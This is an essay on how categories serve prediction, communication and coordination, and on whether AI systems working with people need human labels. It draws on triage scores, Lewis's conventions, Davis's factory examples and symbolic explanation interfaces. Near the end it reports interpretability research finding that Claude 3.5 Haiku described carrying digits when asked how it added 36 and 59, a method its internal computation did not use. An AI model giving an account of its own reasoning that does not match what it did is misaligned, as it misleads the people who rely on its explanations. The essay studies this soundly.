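# Human categories as tools for communication and coordination between AI systems and people

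## What categories do: prediction, communication and coordination

A category is a group of things that someone treats alike for some purpose, such as "door", "mammal", "adult" or "urgent case". Members of a category can differ in many ways, and the textbook chapter *The What and Why of Categories* describes categorising as choosing to attend to some properties and ignore others. People learn tens of thousands of categories along with their first language, and laws, standards and professions add more. Computer programs also form categories, and many of these have no everyday name. The chapter's example is a credit card company's category of transactions that are probably fraudulent for a particular cardholder.

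AI systems that deal with people work with two sorts of categories, the groupings they extract from data and the words their users already use, such as "adult" and "urgent". People disagree about whether the users' words should also shape the system's own reasoning, and the answer depends heavily on what categories are for. Categories serve at least three purposes: they support predictions, let one party tell another something, and let several parties act together.

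### Clusters and what they predict

English has a word for bananas because a curved shape, a yellow or greenish colour and a convenient size tend to occur together in edible objects. Someone told there is a banana in a bag can expect all of these, and a peel too, without looking. People often picture objects as points in a space with one dimension for each property. The points cluster in some regions and are sparse in others. A good category picks out one cluster, so knowing that an object belongs to the category helps predict properties that nobody has observed yet.

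Zack Davis, a blogger who writes on the philosophy of language, works through the arithmetic with an imaginary factory. A conveyor belt carries blue egg-shaped objects, which contain the metal vanadium, and red cubes, which do not. A camera scores each object for blueness and for egg-likeness, on eight-point scales from 0 to 7, and an expensive scanner detects vanadium. A full table of the possible combinations has 8 × 8 × 2 = 128 entries, each with its own probability. But suppose every object belongs to one of three categories *c*: blue egg, red cube, or other. The table then breaks into small pieces:

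P(blueness, shape, vanadium) = Σ P(*c*) × P(blueness | *c*) × P(shape | *c*) × P(vanadium | *c*), summed over the three categories.

This takes 57 numbers, and the saving grows quickly with the number of properties. The formula is exact only if, once the category is known, one property gives no further information about the others. Real categories meet that condition approximately at best. It holds in the factory, where the category is useful when information is missing. Before any observation, an object has a 0.48 chance of being a blue egg. A black-and-white photograph with an egg-likeness score of 7 raises the chance to 0.96, so one can expect the object to be blue and contain vanadium without measuring either property.

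A grouping can carry information and still be a poor one. Davis shows this with a whole number drawn at random from 1 to 8, scoring each guess by its squared error (the square of the gap between the guess and the number). Without further information, the best guess is 4.5 and the average squared error is 5.25. Learning whether the number is odd or even rules out half the possibilities but lowers the error only to 5, so these categories are nearly useless for estimating the number's size. Learning whether it is in 1–4 or 5–8 also rules out half the possibilities, but lowers the error to 1.25.

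### Three jobs in an emergency department

Emergency departments sort arriving patients by urgency, a process called triage, and some now use software to help. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that three American departments introduced between 2021 and 2023. The software uses a patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, existing medical problems and means of arrival to compute the probabilities of three outcomes: intensive care or death in hospital, emergency surgery, and hospital admission. It converts these probabilities into a recommended level from 1, the most urgent, to 5. A high enough probability of either of the first two outcomes leads to level 1 or 2, while the probability of admission guides the choice among levels 3 to 5. The nurse sees the recommended level and a short explanation in plain language within seconds,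 and can assign a different level.

A triage level helps predict what will happen to a patient. *The association between urgency level and hospital admission, mortality and resource utilization* (van Wegen, Fransen and colleagues, 2025) compared three triage scales using records of 696,518 visits to Dutch emergency departments. After adjusting for age, sex and presenting complaint, the risk of admission and of death in hospital rose with urgency. It rose much more steeply on the five-level Emergency Severity Index than on the Manchester scale or the Dutch national one. Only one hospital in the data used that index, so some of the difference may be due to the hospital. Still, the comparison suggests that some ways of sorting the same patients can predict outcomes considerably better than others.

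The nurse also uses the level, so the software needs a label to communicate it. A label is a public word or sign for a category that others can hear or see and use, in this case the digit on the screen. An internal representation is the pattern a system uses to encode something, whether or not any word matches it. In the triage software, that would be the probabilities and intermediate values of the calculation. The screen belongs to the interface, the part of a system that exchanges words with people, while a separate part works out what to do. The software can arrive at "level 2" by weighting numbers and the nurse by looking at a grey, sweating man in a wheelchair, but both must apply the label to roughly the same patients.

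Labels, such as the colours that mark how urgently a patient needs care, rest on convention. Each party follows a shared practice because it expects the others to, and a different practice could have worked. On the Manchester scale, green marks "standard" patients, who may wait up to 120 minutes for a doctor, according to *Which low urgent triaged febrile children are suitable for a fast track?*, a study that used the scale. On the Australian scale, green means 30 minutes, according to *Drinking from the Holy Grail*, a review of triage systems. A nurse who moved between the two and kept reading green the old way could misjudge the permitted wait by 90 minutes. The labels can also change while the categories stay the same. *Undertriage of geriatric trauma patients in the emergency department* describes a department that adapted the five levels of the Emergency Severity Index and then added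 Manchester-style colours.

Finally, the level helps staff coordinate. Patients at levels 1 and 2 go straight to evaluation, and those at 4 and 5 commonly go to a fast-track area, so staff don't have to debate each case. Coordination means making choices that fit together, which can matter whether or not either choice is the best one. Before 2012, British hospitals had no common score for spotting patients who were getting worse. They used a variety of "early warning scores", and staff who changed hospitals met an unfamiliar one. "We were not speaking the same language", the Royal College of Physicians wrote in *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017). The College's national score adds up points for breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature, with two more if the patient needs extra oxygen. A total of 5 or more calls for an urgent review,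 and 7 or more for an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills.

According to the Royal College of Physicians, the new score predicted deterioration as well as the best of the old ones and better than most. A hospital that already used one of the best therefore gained little in prediction, but it gained a number that an ambulance crew, a ward nurse and a doctor from another city would all act on in the same way. The College also says that electronic records that calculate the score automatically must keep the standard scoring and alert thresholds. A program might well find a cut-off that predicts slightly better on its own wards, but if it used that cut-off to issue a "5", the people who received the alert would misread it.

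Two of the inputs to the American triage software, age and sex, are socially loaded categories. These are categories of people, such as race, gender or age group, whose labels carry expectations or affect how others treat their members. "Elderly" predicts some medical facts, and it may also change how a doctor speaks to the patient. Such labels encourage stereotyped inference, which is drawing a conclusion about an individual from what one believes about the group.

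### Whether boundaries depend only on prediction

If categories were used only for prediction, the data would determine their boundaries, at least for anyone who knew what they wanted to predict. *The Categories Were Made For Man, Not Man For The Categories* (2014), an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, argues that people can draw boundaries to suit their purposes. Alexander imagines a traveller telling King Solomon that a whale is not a fish. Solomon's word *dag* covers finned creatures that swim in the sea, and he needs to decide which ministry should handle whale oil. The Ministry of Dag has ships, while the Ministry of Behemah (his word for land animals) has hunters on horseback. Solomon would be wrong to deny that whales have tiny hairs, but whether a whale counts as *dag* depends on what he needs the word for. Biologists classify whales by ancestry because ancestry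 is what they care about, and Alexander adds that their rule is worth keeping because it gets everyone to use the word in the same way.

In the essay, Alexander accepts the cluster picture. The word "planet" bundles traits that tend to occur together, such as being large and round and having a regular orbit cleared of debris. Pluto has only some of these traits, so somebody has to decide whether it counts. Alexander compares the decision to drawing a national border. A foolish border defeats the aims of the people who drew it, but it is not false, and the same is true of a category "fish" made up of herring, dragonflies and asteroids. He argues that sorting people into men and women by how they identify, rather than by their chromosomes, also redraws a boundary and involves no factual error, and that sparing transgender people distress is a good reason to do it.

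Davis rejects the comparison between categories and national borders. People use categories to infer some of a thing's properties from others, but nobody uses a country's border to estimate a place's longitude from its latitude. A category's "boundary" is a way to picture a probabilistic model, so moving it changes the predictions. In the factory example, knowing an object's category cuts the expected squared error about its properties from 13.63 to 1.38. With an irregular boundary that lets in some wrong objects, the error falls only to 4.12, and the wrongly included cubes wear out the drill that processes "blue eggs".

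Values play a limited role in this account. People group cyanide with hemlock as "poison" because they care about human health, and a chemist who had never encountered humans would have no reason to. Davis holds that what people care about determines which properties are worth predicting, and the data then determine the boundary. To show why someone might prefer a less predictive boundary, he describes an engineer who programs the sorting software and owns a share in the firm that supplies the objects. The factory pays two dollars for each object labelled a blue egg and one dollar for each cube, so the engineer profits by widening the definition of "blue egg". Davis concludes that a boundary which departs from the predictive one usually serves to mislead other people or oneself.

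The two positions are closer than they look. Solomon's *dag* is consistent with Davis's view, since whales do cluster with fish for a king who wants to know where an animal lives and how to catch it. The real disagreement is over drawing boundaries for reasons unrelated to predicting the thing itself, such as somebody's welfare. Readers objected to Davis that a speaker who openly announces a new boundary deceives nobody. He answered that, by the same reasoning, a habitual liar whose listeners had learned to discount his claims would not be deceiving them either. That answer seems hasty, because an announced boundary lets the listener work out which cases have moved, and a liar gives no such help. Suppose a short-staffed hospital shifts patients with mild chest pain from level 2 to level 3. If it tells the doctors, they know what level 3 now includes, though they lose some precision. If the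 managers make the change quietly to improve their waiting-time figures, it fits Davis's description exactly.

Davis also concedes that parties who must reach the same decision, but cannot pool everything they know, may do better with a cruder boundary that all of them can check. This matters for any system that works with others. Davis is right that moving a boundary away from the predictive one reduces accuracy, but Alexander is right that the loss can be worthwhile, and when two or more parties are involved, accepting it need not be a sign of bad faith.

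### Labels inside a language model

It is harder to say where the calculation stops and the label begins in a language model than in the triage software. A language model is an AI system that developers train to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and usually train further to act as an assistant. It converts each token of its input into a long list of numbers, which many layers of computation transform, mixing in information from the other tokens. The values at each stage are the model's activations, and its internal representations are patterns in them. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. A chain of thought is text that a model writes for its own use while working towards an answer. Because each new token becomes input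 to the next step, human labels can appear in the middle of the work as well as in the reply.

Must an AI that deals with people use their labels with them, whatever its internal representations are? If so, how far into its reasoning do the labels reach? There are four main views on the second question. The first is that the labels stay at the interface, where the system translates into them from reasoning that runs in other terms. The second is that a system that has to speak in human categories will come to reason in them too. The third is that good categories converge, so a capable system would arrive at much the same groupings as people and have little to translate. The fourth is that the shared vocabulary should itself change, with people adopting new words where the old ones work badly.

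## Why an AI that works with people needs their labels

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis explained how a signal can acquire a meaning without anyone defining it. His model is a two-player game. The sender sees which of two states the world is in and gives one of two signals. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses one of two acts. Each act suits a different state, and both players win if the receiver chooses the one that suits the actual state.

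A common illustration comes from April 1775, when the colonists around Boston needed to know whether British troops were leaving by land or by water. Paul Revere arranged for a lantern signal from a church steeple, "one if by land and two if by sea" (Old North, 2020). The opposite code would have worked equally well. The sexton with the lanterns had four possible policies (one for land and two for sea, the reverse, always one, always two) and the colonists had four ways to respond, which makes sixteen combinations. If land and sea are equally likely, the two combinations in which both sides use the same code succeed every time, two others fail every time, and the remaining twelve succeed half the time. Once both sides share a code, they do worse if either changes policy alone. For example, if the sexton switches to the reverse code, the colonists prepare for the wrong route every time.

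According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Lewis's definition of a convention requires shared expectations and a possible alternative. People must also have roughly the same preferences about the outcomes, and each must want everyone to conform so long as nearly everyone else does. All of this must be common knowledge, so everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

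A computer program may not have the expectations and wants that Lewis's account requires. But several philosophers think the account requires too much even of people, and much simpler learners can arrive at the same result. The Philosophers' Magazine describes a version in which the sexton draws a ball from an urn to decide how many lanterns to hang, and the colonists draw a ball from another urn to decide which route to defend. Each side then puts its ball back, adding a copy if they succeeded. Play is random at first, but with two equally likely states it provably always ends in one of the two codes. In *David Lewis in the Lab*, Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues found that small groups of people also formed such conventions quickly, though less readily when there were more than two states or when some states were more likely than others.

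An AI that works with people needs their labels because those people usually have an established code before it arrives. Its designers might prefer a code that reversed the labels' meanings, and nothing would be wrong with that code in itself, but the system would mislead everyone who used the existing one. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car, which needs to know local driving conventions and understand a police officer's wave. A system that worked alone could use its own marks. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) makes a similar point about people, arguing that one person can have conventions that coordinate past and future selves.

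### Agreeing on where a category ends

In the lantern game the states are fixed, and the players only have to agree on which signal goes with which state. With categories, they also have to agree on where one kind of thing ends and the next begins. Davis gives an example where two partners do best with a boundary that someone who could see everything would never draw.

Objects come in two kinds, A and B, which we can take to be equally common. Each object has forty measurements, and each measurement is a whole number from 1 to 4. The chances are the same for all forty:

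| Value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance if the object is an A | 4/16 | 7/16 | 4/16 | 1/16 |
| Chance if the object is a B | 1/16 | 4/16 | 7/16 | 4/16 |

Each measurement is weak evidence of an object's kind, but the measurements are independent once the kind is known, so together they identify it with near certainty. In *The Univariate Fallacy*, where Davis introduced these distributions, he drew one object at random from kind A, and its forty measurements gave a probability of 0.99999 that it was an A.

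Now two partners have to sort the objects, and each sees only one measurement, a different one of the forty. The best rule is to guess A on seeing 1 or 2 and B on seeing 3 or 4, which is right with probability 4/16 + 7/16 = 11/16, or about 69%. Both partners are right (11/16)² = 47% of the time and both are wrong (5/16)² = 10% of the time, so they agree only 57% of the time, which is bad if they need to act together.

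Davis then adds a forty-first measurement, which is 0 for three quarters of As and one quarter of Bs, and 1 for the rest. It has no effect on anything the partners care about. But if both can see it, and both call an object "A" when it is 0 and "B" when it is 1, they always agree, and the chance that both are right rises from 47% to 75%.

They might even arrive at this rule without discussing it. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people when and where they would try to meet a friend in New York if the two couldn't talk beforehand, and most chose noon at Grand Central Station. Such an answer is a focal point, an option that stands out enough for each person to expect the other to choose it. The forty-first measurement stands out because it is the most informative. Davis notes that partners could also get stuck with a focal point less informative than the alternatives.

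Davis gives 1.585 bits as the information in the forty-first measurement and about 1.18 for each of the others, but these figures are average shifts in log-odds (the base-2 logarithm of the odds). A reading of 0 or 1 on the forty-first moves the odds from 1:1 to 3:1 in favor of one kind or the other, and log₂ 3 is 1.585. A quarter of those shifts favor the wrong kind, yet they count toward the average as if they were just as useful. The usual measure of what an observation reveals is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty. It cannot exceed 1 bit here, because the choice between A and B involves only one bit of uncertainty. By this measure, the forty-first measurement provides about 0.19 bits and each of the others about 0.12. Davis's ranking is right, but even the best single measurement leaves most of the uncertainty in place.

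### When one of the partners is an AI

Suppose now that one partner is an AI that sees all forty measurements and multiplies the odds correctly, and the other is a person who sees only the forty-first. The AI identifies the kind correctly more than 99% of the time. If it labels objects by its own estimate, though, it matches the person only about 75% of the time, because the person's rule is wrong about a quarter of the objects. The possibilities compare as follows:

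| How the two partners apply the labels | They agree | Both are right |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, each using a different one of the forty | 57% | 47% |
| Both partners using the forty-first | 100% | 75% |
| AI using all forty, person using the forty-first | 75% | 75% |
| Person accepting the AI's label | 100% | over 99% |

The second and third rows show what an AI gains by adopting the person's rule. Both partners are right equally often either way, but in the remaining quarter of cases they now make the same mistake, where before one would have been right and the other wrong. A shared rule also improves accuracy for two people with poor information, but for a well-informed AI it improves only agreement, so the argument applies only where agreement is valuable in itself.

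Davis's real-world example is the age of majority, the age at which the law starts to treat someone as an adult. Whether a person should be able to vote or sign a contract depends on things like judgement, foresight and experience, and the number of years since their birth has no direct bearing on any of these. Calling a particular fourteen-year-old "mature" conveys something, but others can't easily check it and may have reasons to doubt whoever says it, whereas everyone can check a date of birth. If a society can't agree on how to measure maturity, but agrees that most twenty-five-year-olds have it and most eleven-year-olds don't, it can settle on a birthday in between. That cutoff will unfairly exclude some capable teenagers and include some adults who lack the maturity it is meant to track.

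Suppose an AI that judges maturity very well works for a letting agency in a country where adulthood begins at eighteen. A colleague asks whether a seventeen-year-old applicant is an adult. If the AI says yes because she is more sensible than most thirty-year-olds, the agency may sign a contract that a court will not enforce against her. The landlord, the agency and the court all need to use "adult" for the same people, even though a better judge of character would draw the line elsewhere. The AI can still give the colleague useful information in ordinary words by saying that she seems likely to pay her rent on time.

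Davis sees the need for such crude categories as a drawback of getting people to work together. He doesn't think it gives people or machines a reason to be less precise in their own thinking.

The last row of the table is harder to dismiss, because if the person accepts the AI's verdict, the two agree every time and are nearly always right. People already defer to an authority on some categories. Davis gives the example of eggs. A manual defines "Grade AA", but for most shoppers a Grade AA egg is one that the US Department of Agriculture has certified. An AI could in principle take the department's place.

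Deferring to a system in this way works only if people trust it and have its verdict whenever they use the label, including on the phone to someone who has never heard of the system. Some of them also need a test of their own so that they can challenge the system, as nurses can with the American triage software. Davis adds that once a label brings advantages, people will try to get it without the qualities it used to indicate. His example is the finance industry, where nearly everyone seems to be a vice president. A complicated verdict that few people can check may be especially open to this. Even where deference works, it changes only who applies the label. The two sides still share it, and the shopper still has to know what "Grade AA" is good for.

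### Why partners may want fewer categories

In Davis's example the partners agree because they use the same evidence. Partners can also improve agreement by using fewer, broader categories. *Categorization and Coordination* (Daskalova and Vriend, 2020) studies people who use categories to make predictions and who may also want their predictions to match. It finds that wanting to coordinate can give people a reason to use broader categories when chance affects outcomes, but not when the same circumstances always lead to the same outcome.

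An invented example shows how this can happen. Two nurses want to predict how likely a patient is to be admitted. There are two types of patient, with true admission rates of 40% and 60%, and each nurse has seen twenty of each type, with no patients in common. If a nurse estimates the two rates separately, her expected squared error is 0.012. If she predicts one rate for everybody, it rises to 0.016. But a single rate draws on twice as many cases, so the two nurses' estimates differ less by chance, and the expected squared gap between them falls from 0.024 to 0.012. If the nurses care equally about accuracy and agreement, they do better with the single broad category, because the error and the gap add up to 0.028 instead of 0.036.

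If only one nurse lumps the types together, the squared gap is 0.028, wider than if both had kept them apart, so neither nurse gains by lumping alone. They face the kind of coordination problem Lewis described, here over which categories to use. If chance played no part, both nurses would learn the same thing from one patient of each type, and lumping would only lose information.

With fewer than twelve patients of each type, lumping would also make each nurse more accurate. Similarly, the earlier preprint of *Categorization and Coordination* first shows that coarse categories can be best even for someone predicting alone from limited experience, then adds the motive to coordinate. *Categorization in Games* (Jehiel and Mohlin, 2025) applies the same trade-off between bias and random error to players forming beliefs about their opponents' behaviour.

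An AI trained on a million patients would have little random error and no reason of its own to group them into broad categories. Its human colleagues would each have learned from a few dozen cases, and might have good reasons for using broad categories. If so, an AI that used only its own twelve fine grades where they use two would have categories more accurate than they could use.

### Whether labels bring people's categories together

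In these models, people adjust their categories when they need to agree. Suffill, Branigan and Pickering (2019), in *Novel Labels Increase Category Coherence, But Only When People Have the Goal*, tested whether new words help them do this. In the first experiment, 200 people sorted 72 greyscale photographs of mountains, 24 at a time, into two groups in whatever way made sense to them. Half of them dragged the pictures into blank spaces, and the other half into spaces labelled with made-up words such as "rah" or "jib". The second experiment repeated this with 200 new people, who were told that their sorting should also make sense to another person and that a partner would sort the same pictures separately.

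The researchers then compared people's groupings by checking, for each of the 276 possible pairs of pictures in a set, whether two people agreed on putting the pair together or apart. In the first experiment, labels made no significant difference, with an average score of 0.28 with them and 0.29 without. In the second, people with labels sorted more alike, scoring 0.29 against 0.27 for people without them. Suffill and colleagues analysed the two experiments together and found that the effect of labels depended on whether people had the goal of coordinating.

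This result should be read cautiously because the difference is small, around 5.5 pairs out of 276 according to the paper. The scores also can't be plain percentages of agreement, because people who sorted at random into two similar-sized groups would agree on about half the pairs. And the people who had both labels and the goal of coordinating only reached 0.29, the same as those in the first experiment who had neither. Labels seem to have offset a slight drop among people who tried to coordinate without them.

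The set-up was demanding, though, because participants never saw each other's work and the analysis never compared two people who had the same made-up words. Any effect of the labels therefore arose without communication between participants. Suffill and colleagues suggest that a label prompts someone who has another person in mind to choose features that the other person would also find sensible. When partners can communicate, the effects may be larger or may not appear. In a study that Suffill and colleagues describe, pairs who built a toy car or spaceship together and developed shared names for the bricks later sorted them more alike than pairs without shared names. But *Role of labelling and interaction in the development of linguistic category coherence* (Suffill, 2019) found that explicit coordination did not always bring native and second-language speakers of English closer together.

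Two people can see the same word on their screens and mean different things by it. Similarly, an AI system can apply the label "urgent" to different patients than the nurses would, so its designers have to check which patients the system labels urgent.

### Why the AI usually adapts

In Lewis's game, if a sender and receiver use opposite codes, either one can fix the problem equally well by switching, so the game doesn't settle which side should change. The reasons for expecting the AI to switch come from outside the game and mostly concern how hard switching would be for each side.

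Learning a convention takes effort. In the philosopher Tyler Burge's account, part of what makes a language conventional is that its speakers could have learned a different one that served them about as well, with comparable effort. People have already put a lot of effort into learning the language they have. A language model learns human words as it learns to predict human text, so its developers get most of the vocabulary without separate work. Other systems need a conversion step, like the one in the triage software, but engineers build it once and every copy of the program can use it.

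The difference grows with the number of users. If a hospital with two hundred staff buys a program that has its own labels, either the program has to change or two hundred people have to retrain. Those people also talk to each other, to ambulance crews and to patients. Suppose a nurse must use one set of labels in all her conversations, and a mismatch is equally bad whoever the listener is. Switching to the program's labels on her own helps only if more than half of her exchanges are with the program, even if learning them takes no effort. She could learn both sets and keep track of which applies, but that makes mistakes more likely, such as misreading a green label after moving between hospitals.

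This is one reason established conventions are hard to displace. Some theorists, including the economist Robert Sugden, define a convention partly by its resistance to newcomers who follow a different practice. Written rules and records add to this resistance. Statutes, contracts, insurance policies and decades of medical records use the existing words, and changing how a hospital's staff speak doesn't change those documents. Some written rules, like the Royal College of Physicians' standard thresholds, bind the software as well as the staff.

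Human labels vary between groups. Triage colours and legal ages, for example, differ between countries. The relevant labels for an AI are those of the people it is dealing with, and people themselves adjust their labels in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes simulations and experiments by Robert Hawkins and colleagues on conventions that speakers tailor to a particular partner. An AI that serves many groups may have to adjust more often than any person does, and it may be able to do so more easily.

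A small team of specialists might do better to learn the machine's concepts if they work mainly with one system and their own categories are poor, and people can sometimes learn such concepts. Which side should adapt could also change as people have more of their conversations with AI systems. For now, having the machine learn people's categories nearly always requires fewer learners and less rewriting than the reverse.

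### Whether data or examples could replace labels

Perhaps an AI could avoid the problem by showing people its measurements, pointing to a region of a scan or demonstrating what to do, and leaving the categories to them. This is the best solution in one ideal case. Davis notes that if both partners could share observations without spending time or effort, and could calculate perfectly, they would pool everything, work out the correct probability and act on it, and would have no use for the forty-first measurement.

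People are far from this ideal. A doctor can't combine forty numbers by eye, let alone do it for forty patients in a shift. A label is useful because it replaces those numbers with something the doctor can say in a second and remember the next day. The doctor also has to make a definite decision, such as whether to admit the patient or send her home, and the forms and procedures for carrying it out use categories. If the AI doesn't supply the category, the doctor has to work it out from data the AI was better able to interpret.

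The difficulty with examples is that any set of them fits many rules. If an AI points to three young people with sprained ankles and says "patients like these go to the fast-track area", it might mean minor injuries, young patients or anyone who can wait. More examples would narrow the possibilities, but never to a single rule. Sugden uses an old puzzle about induction to make the same point about conventions. If my partner has made the same choice in every round so far, her record fits the rule "always make this choice" and the rule "make this choice until today and the other one from tomorrow" equally well. To coordinate using past cases, we must already agree about which patterns are natural to continue. An AI whose internal representations differ from ours may find other patterns natural, and then its demonstrations could mislead people without either side noticing.

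Labels don't escape the problem entirely, because people learn words from examples too, but speakers of a language have largely solved it through years of using the words and correcting one another. An AI can draw on that shared practice by saying "minor injury", but not by showing its three ankle examples. Some evidence also suggests that words help people learn categories in a way that other cues don't. In a 2007 experiment by Lupyan, Rakison and McClelland, which Suffill and colleagues cite, people learned to tell friendly aliens from unfriendly ones. Made-up names for the two kinds improved their learning, whether printed or spoken, but a cue showing where each alien lived did not.

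Pictures and demonstrations work better than words for some purposes. An outline on a scan shows a surgeon where a tumour ends more precisely than any description, and it is easier to learn a knot from a demonstration than from a definition. But the surgeon also needs to know that the outline marks a tumour and not a scanner artefact, and a word is the quickest way to say so. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues have proposed giving AI systems an interface of human-readable symbols for such exchanges, whatever representations the systems use internally.

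## The view that human categories stay at the interface

On this view, an AI should use people's categories when it talks to them and whatever works best when it reasons. In Davis's example with forty-one measurements, the AI can call an object "A" by the rule it shares with its human partner and still act on its own, more accurate estimate when it works alone. If the shared rule replaced that estimate, the AI would lose accuracy even in decisions that nobody else has to match. The interface view is meant to limit the inaccuracy of crude categories to the conversation, which fits Davis's remark that coordination is no reason to think less precisely.

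Keeping the labels separate also makes it easier to serve groups that define them differently. A triage program that estimates how long patients can safely wait could use "green" in the Manchester sense in one hospital and in the Australian sense in another. Its developers would only have to change the last step, which turns the estimate into a color.

### A separate layer for explanations and advice

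*Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2021) describes a design of this kind. The system makes its decisions entirely with its own internal model, which may consist of learned patterns that no person can read. A separate symbolic interface, built from concepts the user already has, carries explanations to the user and advice back to the system. The design leaves open whether a highly intelligent machine needs symbols for its own reasoning. People do need them, and Kambhampati and colleagues see little reason to expect that abstractions a machine develops for its own efficiency will match the ones people use.

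*Bridging the Gap* (2020), an earlier paper from the same group, describes a system that produces such explanations and tests it in user studies. The system answers questions of the form "why this plan and not the one I expected?" Suppose a nurse asks a delivery robot why it took the lift when she expected it to use the ramp. The robot's planner works with sensor readings and learned numbers, which wouldn't explain the choice to her. A separate program starts from a list of the nurse's own concepts, such as "loaded", "wet floor" and "corridor busy", each with a classifier that judges whether the concept applies in a given situation. The program samples situations from the planner's model, tries the ramp in each and checks which concepts applied when the attempt succeeded or failed. If the ramp never works with a load, the program can tell the nurse that the robot can't use the ramp while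 loaded. It also estimates its confidence in the explanation, since the classifiers make mistakes and the sample may be too small.

People can also use human categories to advise AI systems. In a system called EXPAND, a program learns from images while a person marks its actions as good or bad and names the objects that mattered. An object detector converts each name into a region of the image. The program still works with pixels, but the regions give it a hint about which ones to attend to.

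### Collecting, grounding and extending the vocabulary

Someone first has to collect the concepts. Users and developers can supply them, and more can be extracted from documents or taken from existing tools that label everyday objects in pictures. Specialist concepts take more effort to gather, so Kambhampati and colleagues suggest shared databases that many systems could use.

Each concept then needs grounding, which means linking the word to the data the system receives. The link should match the way the user would apply the word. For "door", pictures labelled by paid strangers are good enough, because people mostly agree about doors. For "looks unwell", developers might need the nurses to mark cases that fit and cases that don't. The resulting classifiers will still sometimes be wrong. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, an explanation that uses five concepts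 will have all five right only 77% of the time. The user can't see these errors, because "the robot was loaded" reads the same whether or not the classifier was right, so the system has to allow for them or check with the user.

The vocabulary will also have gaps. If the ramp fails only when a fire door swings open, and the nurse's list has no concept for that, the program will find no explanation that fits. It can then ask for new concepts, perhaps after highlighting the part of the scene that mattered. A gap is harder to detect when the system is interpreting what a person does. A robot might see a nurse avoid a corridor every afternoon while patients are asleep. If it has the concept "busy" but not "quiet hours", and the corridor is also busy then, it may settle on the wrong reason without any sign that a concept is missing. Kambhampati and colleagues advise that the system always keep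 some uncertainty about such conclusions. They also foresee systems with useful concepts that no person has yet. The system would have to teach people these concepts, which would change the shared vocabulary.

### Using words without knowing everything about them

People often use words that they couldn't apply reliably by themselves. Most owners of gold rings can't tell gold from a good imitation. The philosopher Hilary Putnam called this a division of linguistic labour. In *Reference Without Deference*, Cappelen and Deutsch quote a passage in which he says that anyone who cares about gold has to learn the word but doesn't have to learn how to recognise the metal, because other speakers can recognise it.

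McKinsey's *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'* retells a related example that Burge gave in 1979. A man correctly believes that he has had arthritis in his ankles for a long time, and then decides that he has it in his thigh as well. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, since arthritis is a disease of the joints, and he accepts the correction. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and history, in a community whose doctors use "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments that includes the one in his thigh. There, the same sentence, "I have arthritis in my thigh," is true, only because other people use the word differently.

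If Burge is right, a speaker's internal states don't fully determine what the speaker's words mean. An AI could then use "arthritis" in its ordinary sense even if its internal representations group diseases quite differently. It might know far more medicine than its users and still defer to them about what the word covers, because they are the ones who act on it.

Many philosophers think the man's word "arthritis" has its public meaning because he defers to his doctor. Cappelen and Deutsch argue that neither Putnam nor Burge said this, and that it is false. An expert on arthritis may speak only Mandarin and never have heard the English word, and a patient who trusts a religious guru over doctors still means arthritis when he says "arthritis". If they are right, the interface view becomes easier to defend, since a program might not be capable of an attitude such as deference. The program would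 still need correction, because it could use a word with its public meaning and still misapply it. The man meant arthritis when he wrongly said he had it in his thigh, and an AI can mean "urgent" in the usual sense and apply it to the wrong patients.

Burge's own conclusion fits this view less well. According to the course notes from MIT Open Learning Library, he held that the man in the imagined community also lacks the thoughts about arthritis that he has in ours. Public categories would then partly determine what people think as well as what they say. A defender can reply that the thought experiment stipulates that the two versions of the man are physically identical, so the processes that take him from one thought to the next are the same in both. The interface view is a claim about those processes, so it is compatible with the community helping to determine what a system's states are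 about.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They looked for features, which are patterns in the model's activations that respond to a recognisable kind of input or favour a recognisable kind of output. Two groups of features worked in parallel. One group estimated the sum by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get roughly 92. The other group dealt with the last digit, and included a feature that responds to a 6 and a 9 and indicates a sum ending in 5, like an entry in a memorised table. Together, the two results give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

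The researchers had asked for the answer in one word. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the features behind the answer were the same two groups as before. The researchers suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Its explanations imitate those in its training text, while its way of adding developed because it produced good predictions.

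*Circuit Tracing* explains that its method follows the steps of a "replacement model", a more readable approximation of the original, so it may miss part of what the original does. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also a small model by current standards. It could not write out any working before it answered, so the question was about something that had happened inside a single step of text generation. Within those limits, the result fits the interface view, because the internal steps are ones no school teaches and the answer is in ordinary numerals, but the explanation poses a problem.

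### Explaining a method the system did not use

The researchers asked a question in plain words and got a reply that a schoolchild could follow, but the reply was false. How much that matters depends on why someone asks. A child who wants to learn addition loses nothing, because carrying is a good method. Someone deciding what to use the model for could be misled into expecting it to add twenty-digit numbers the same way as two-digit ones, as a person who carries the one can. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) cites work by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that language models do arithmetic with rules of thumb rather than a general algorithm. In the paper's own tests, exact accuracy collapsed when the numbers had more digits, even where the model's internal representation of them had improved.

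Defenders can reply that Claude had no interface of the kind they propose. The robot's explanation came from a program that repeatedly tested the planner, while Claude's came from what explanations of addition usually look like. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that standard training aims only at prediction, so it doesn't produce explanations whose parts are tied to how the model predicts.

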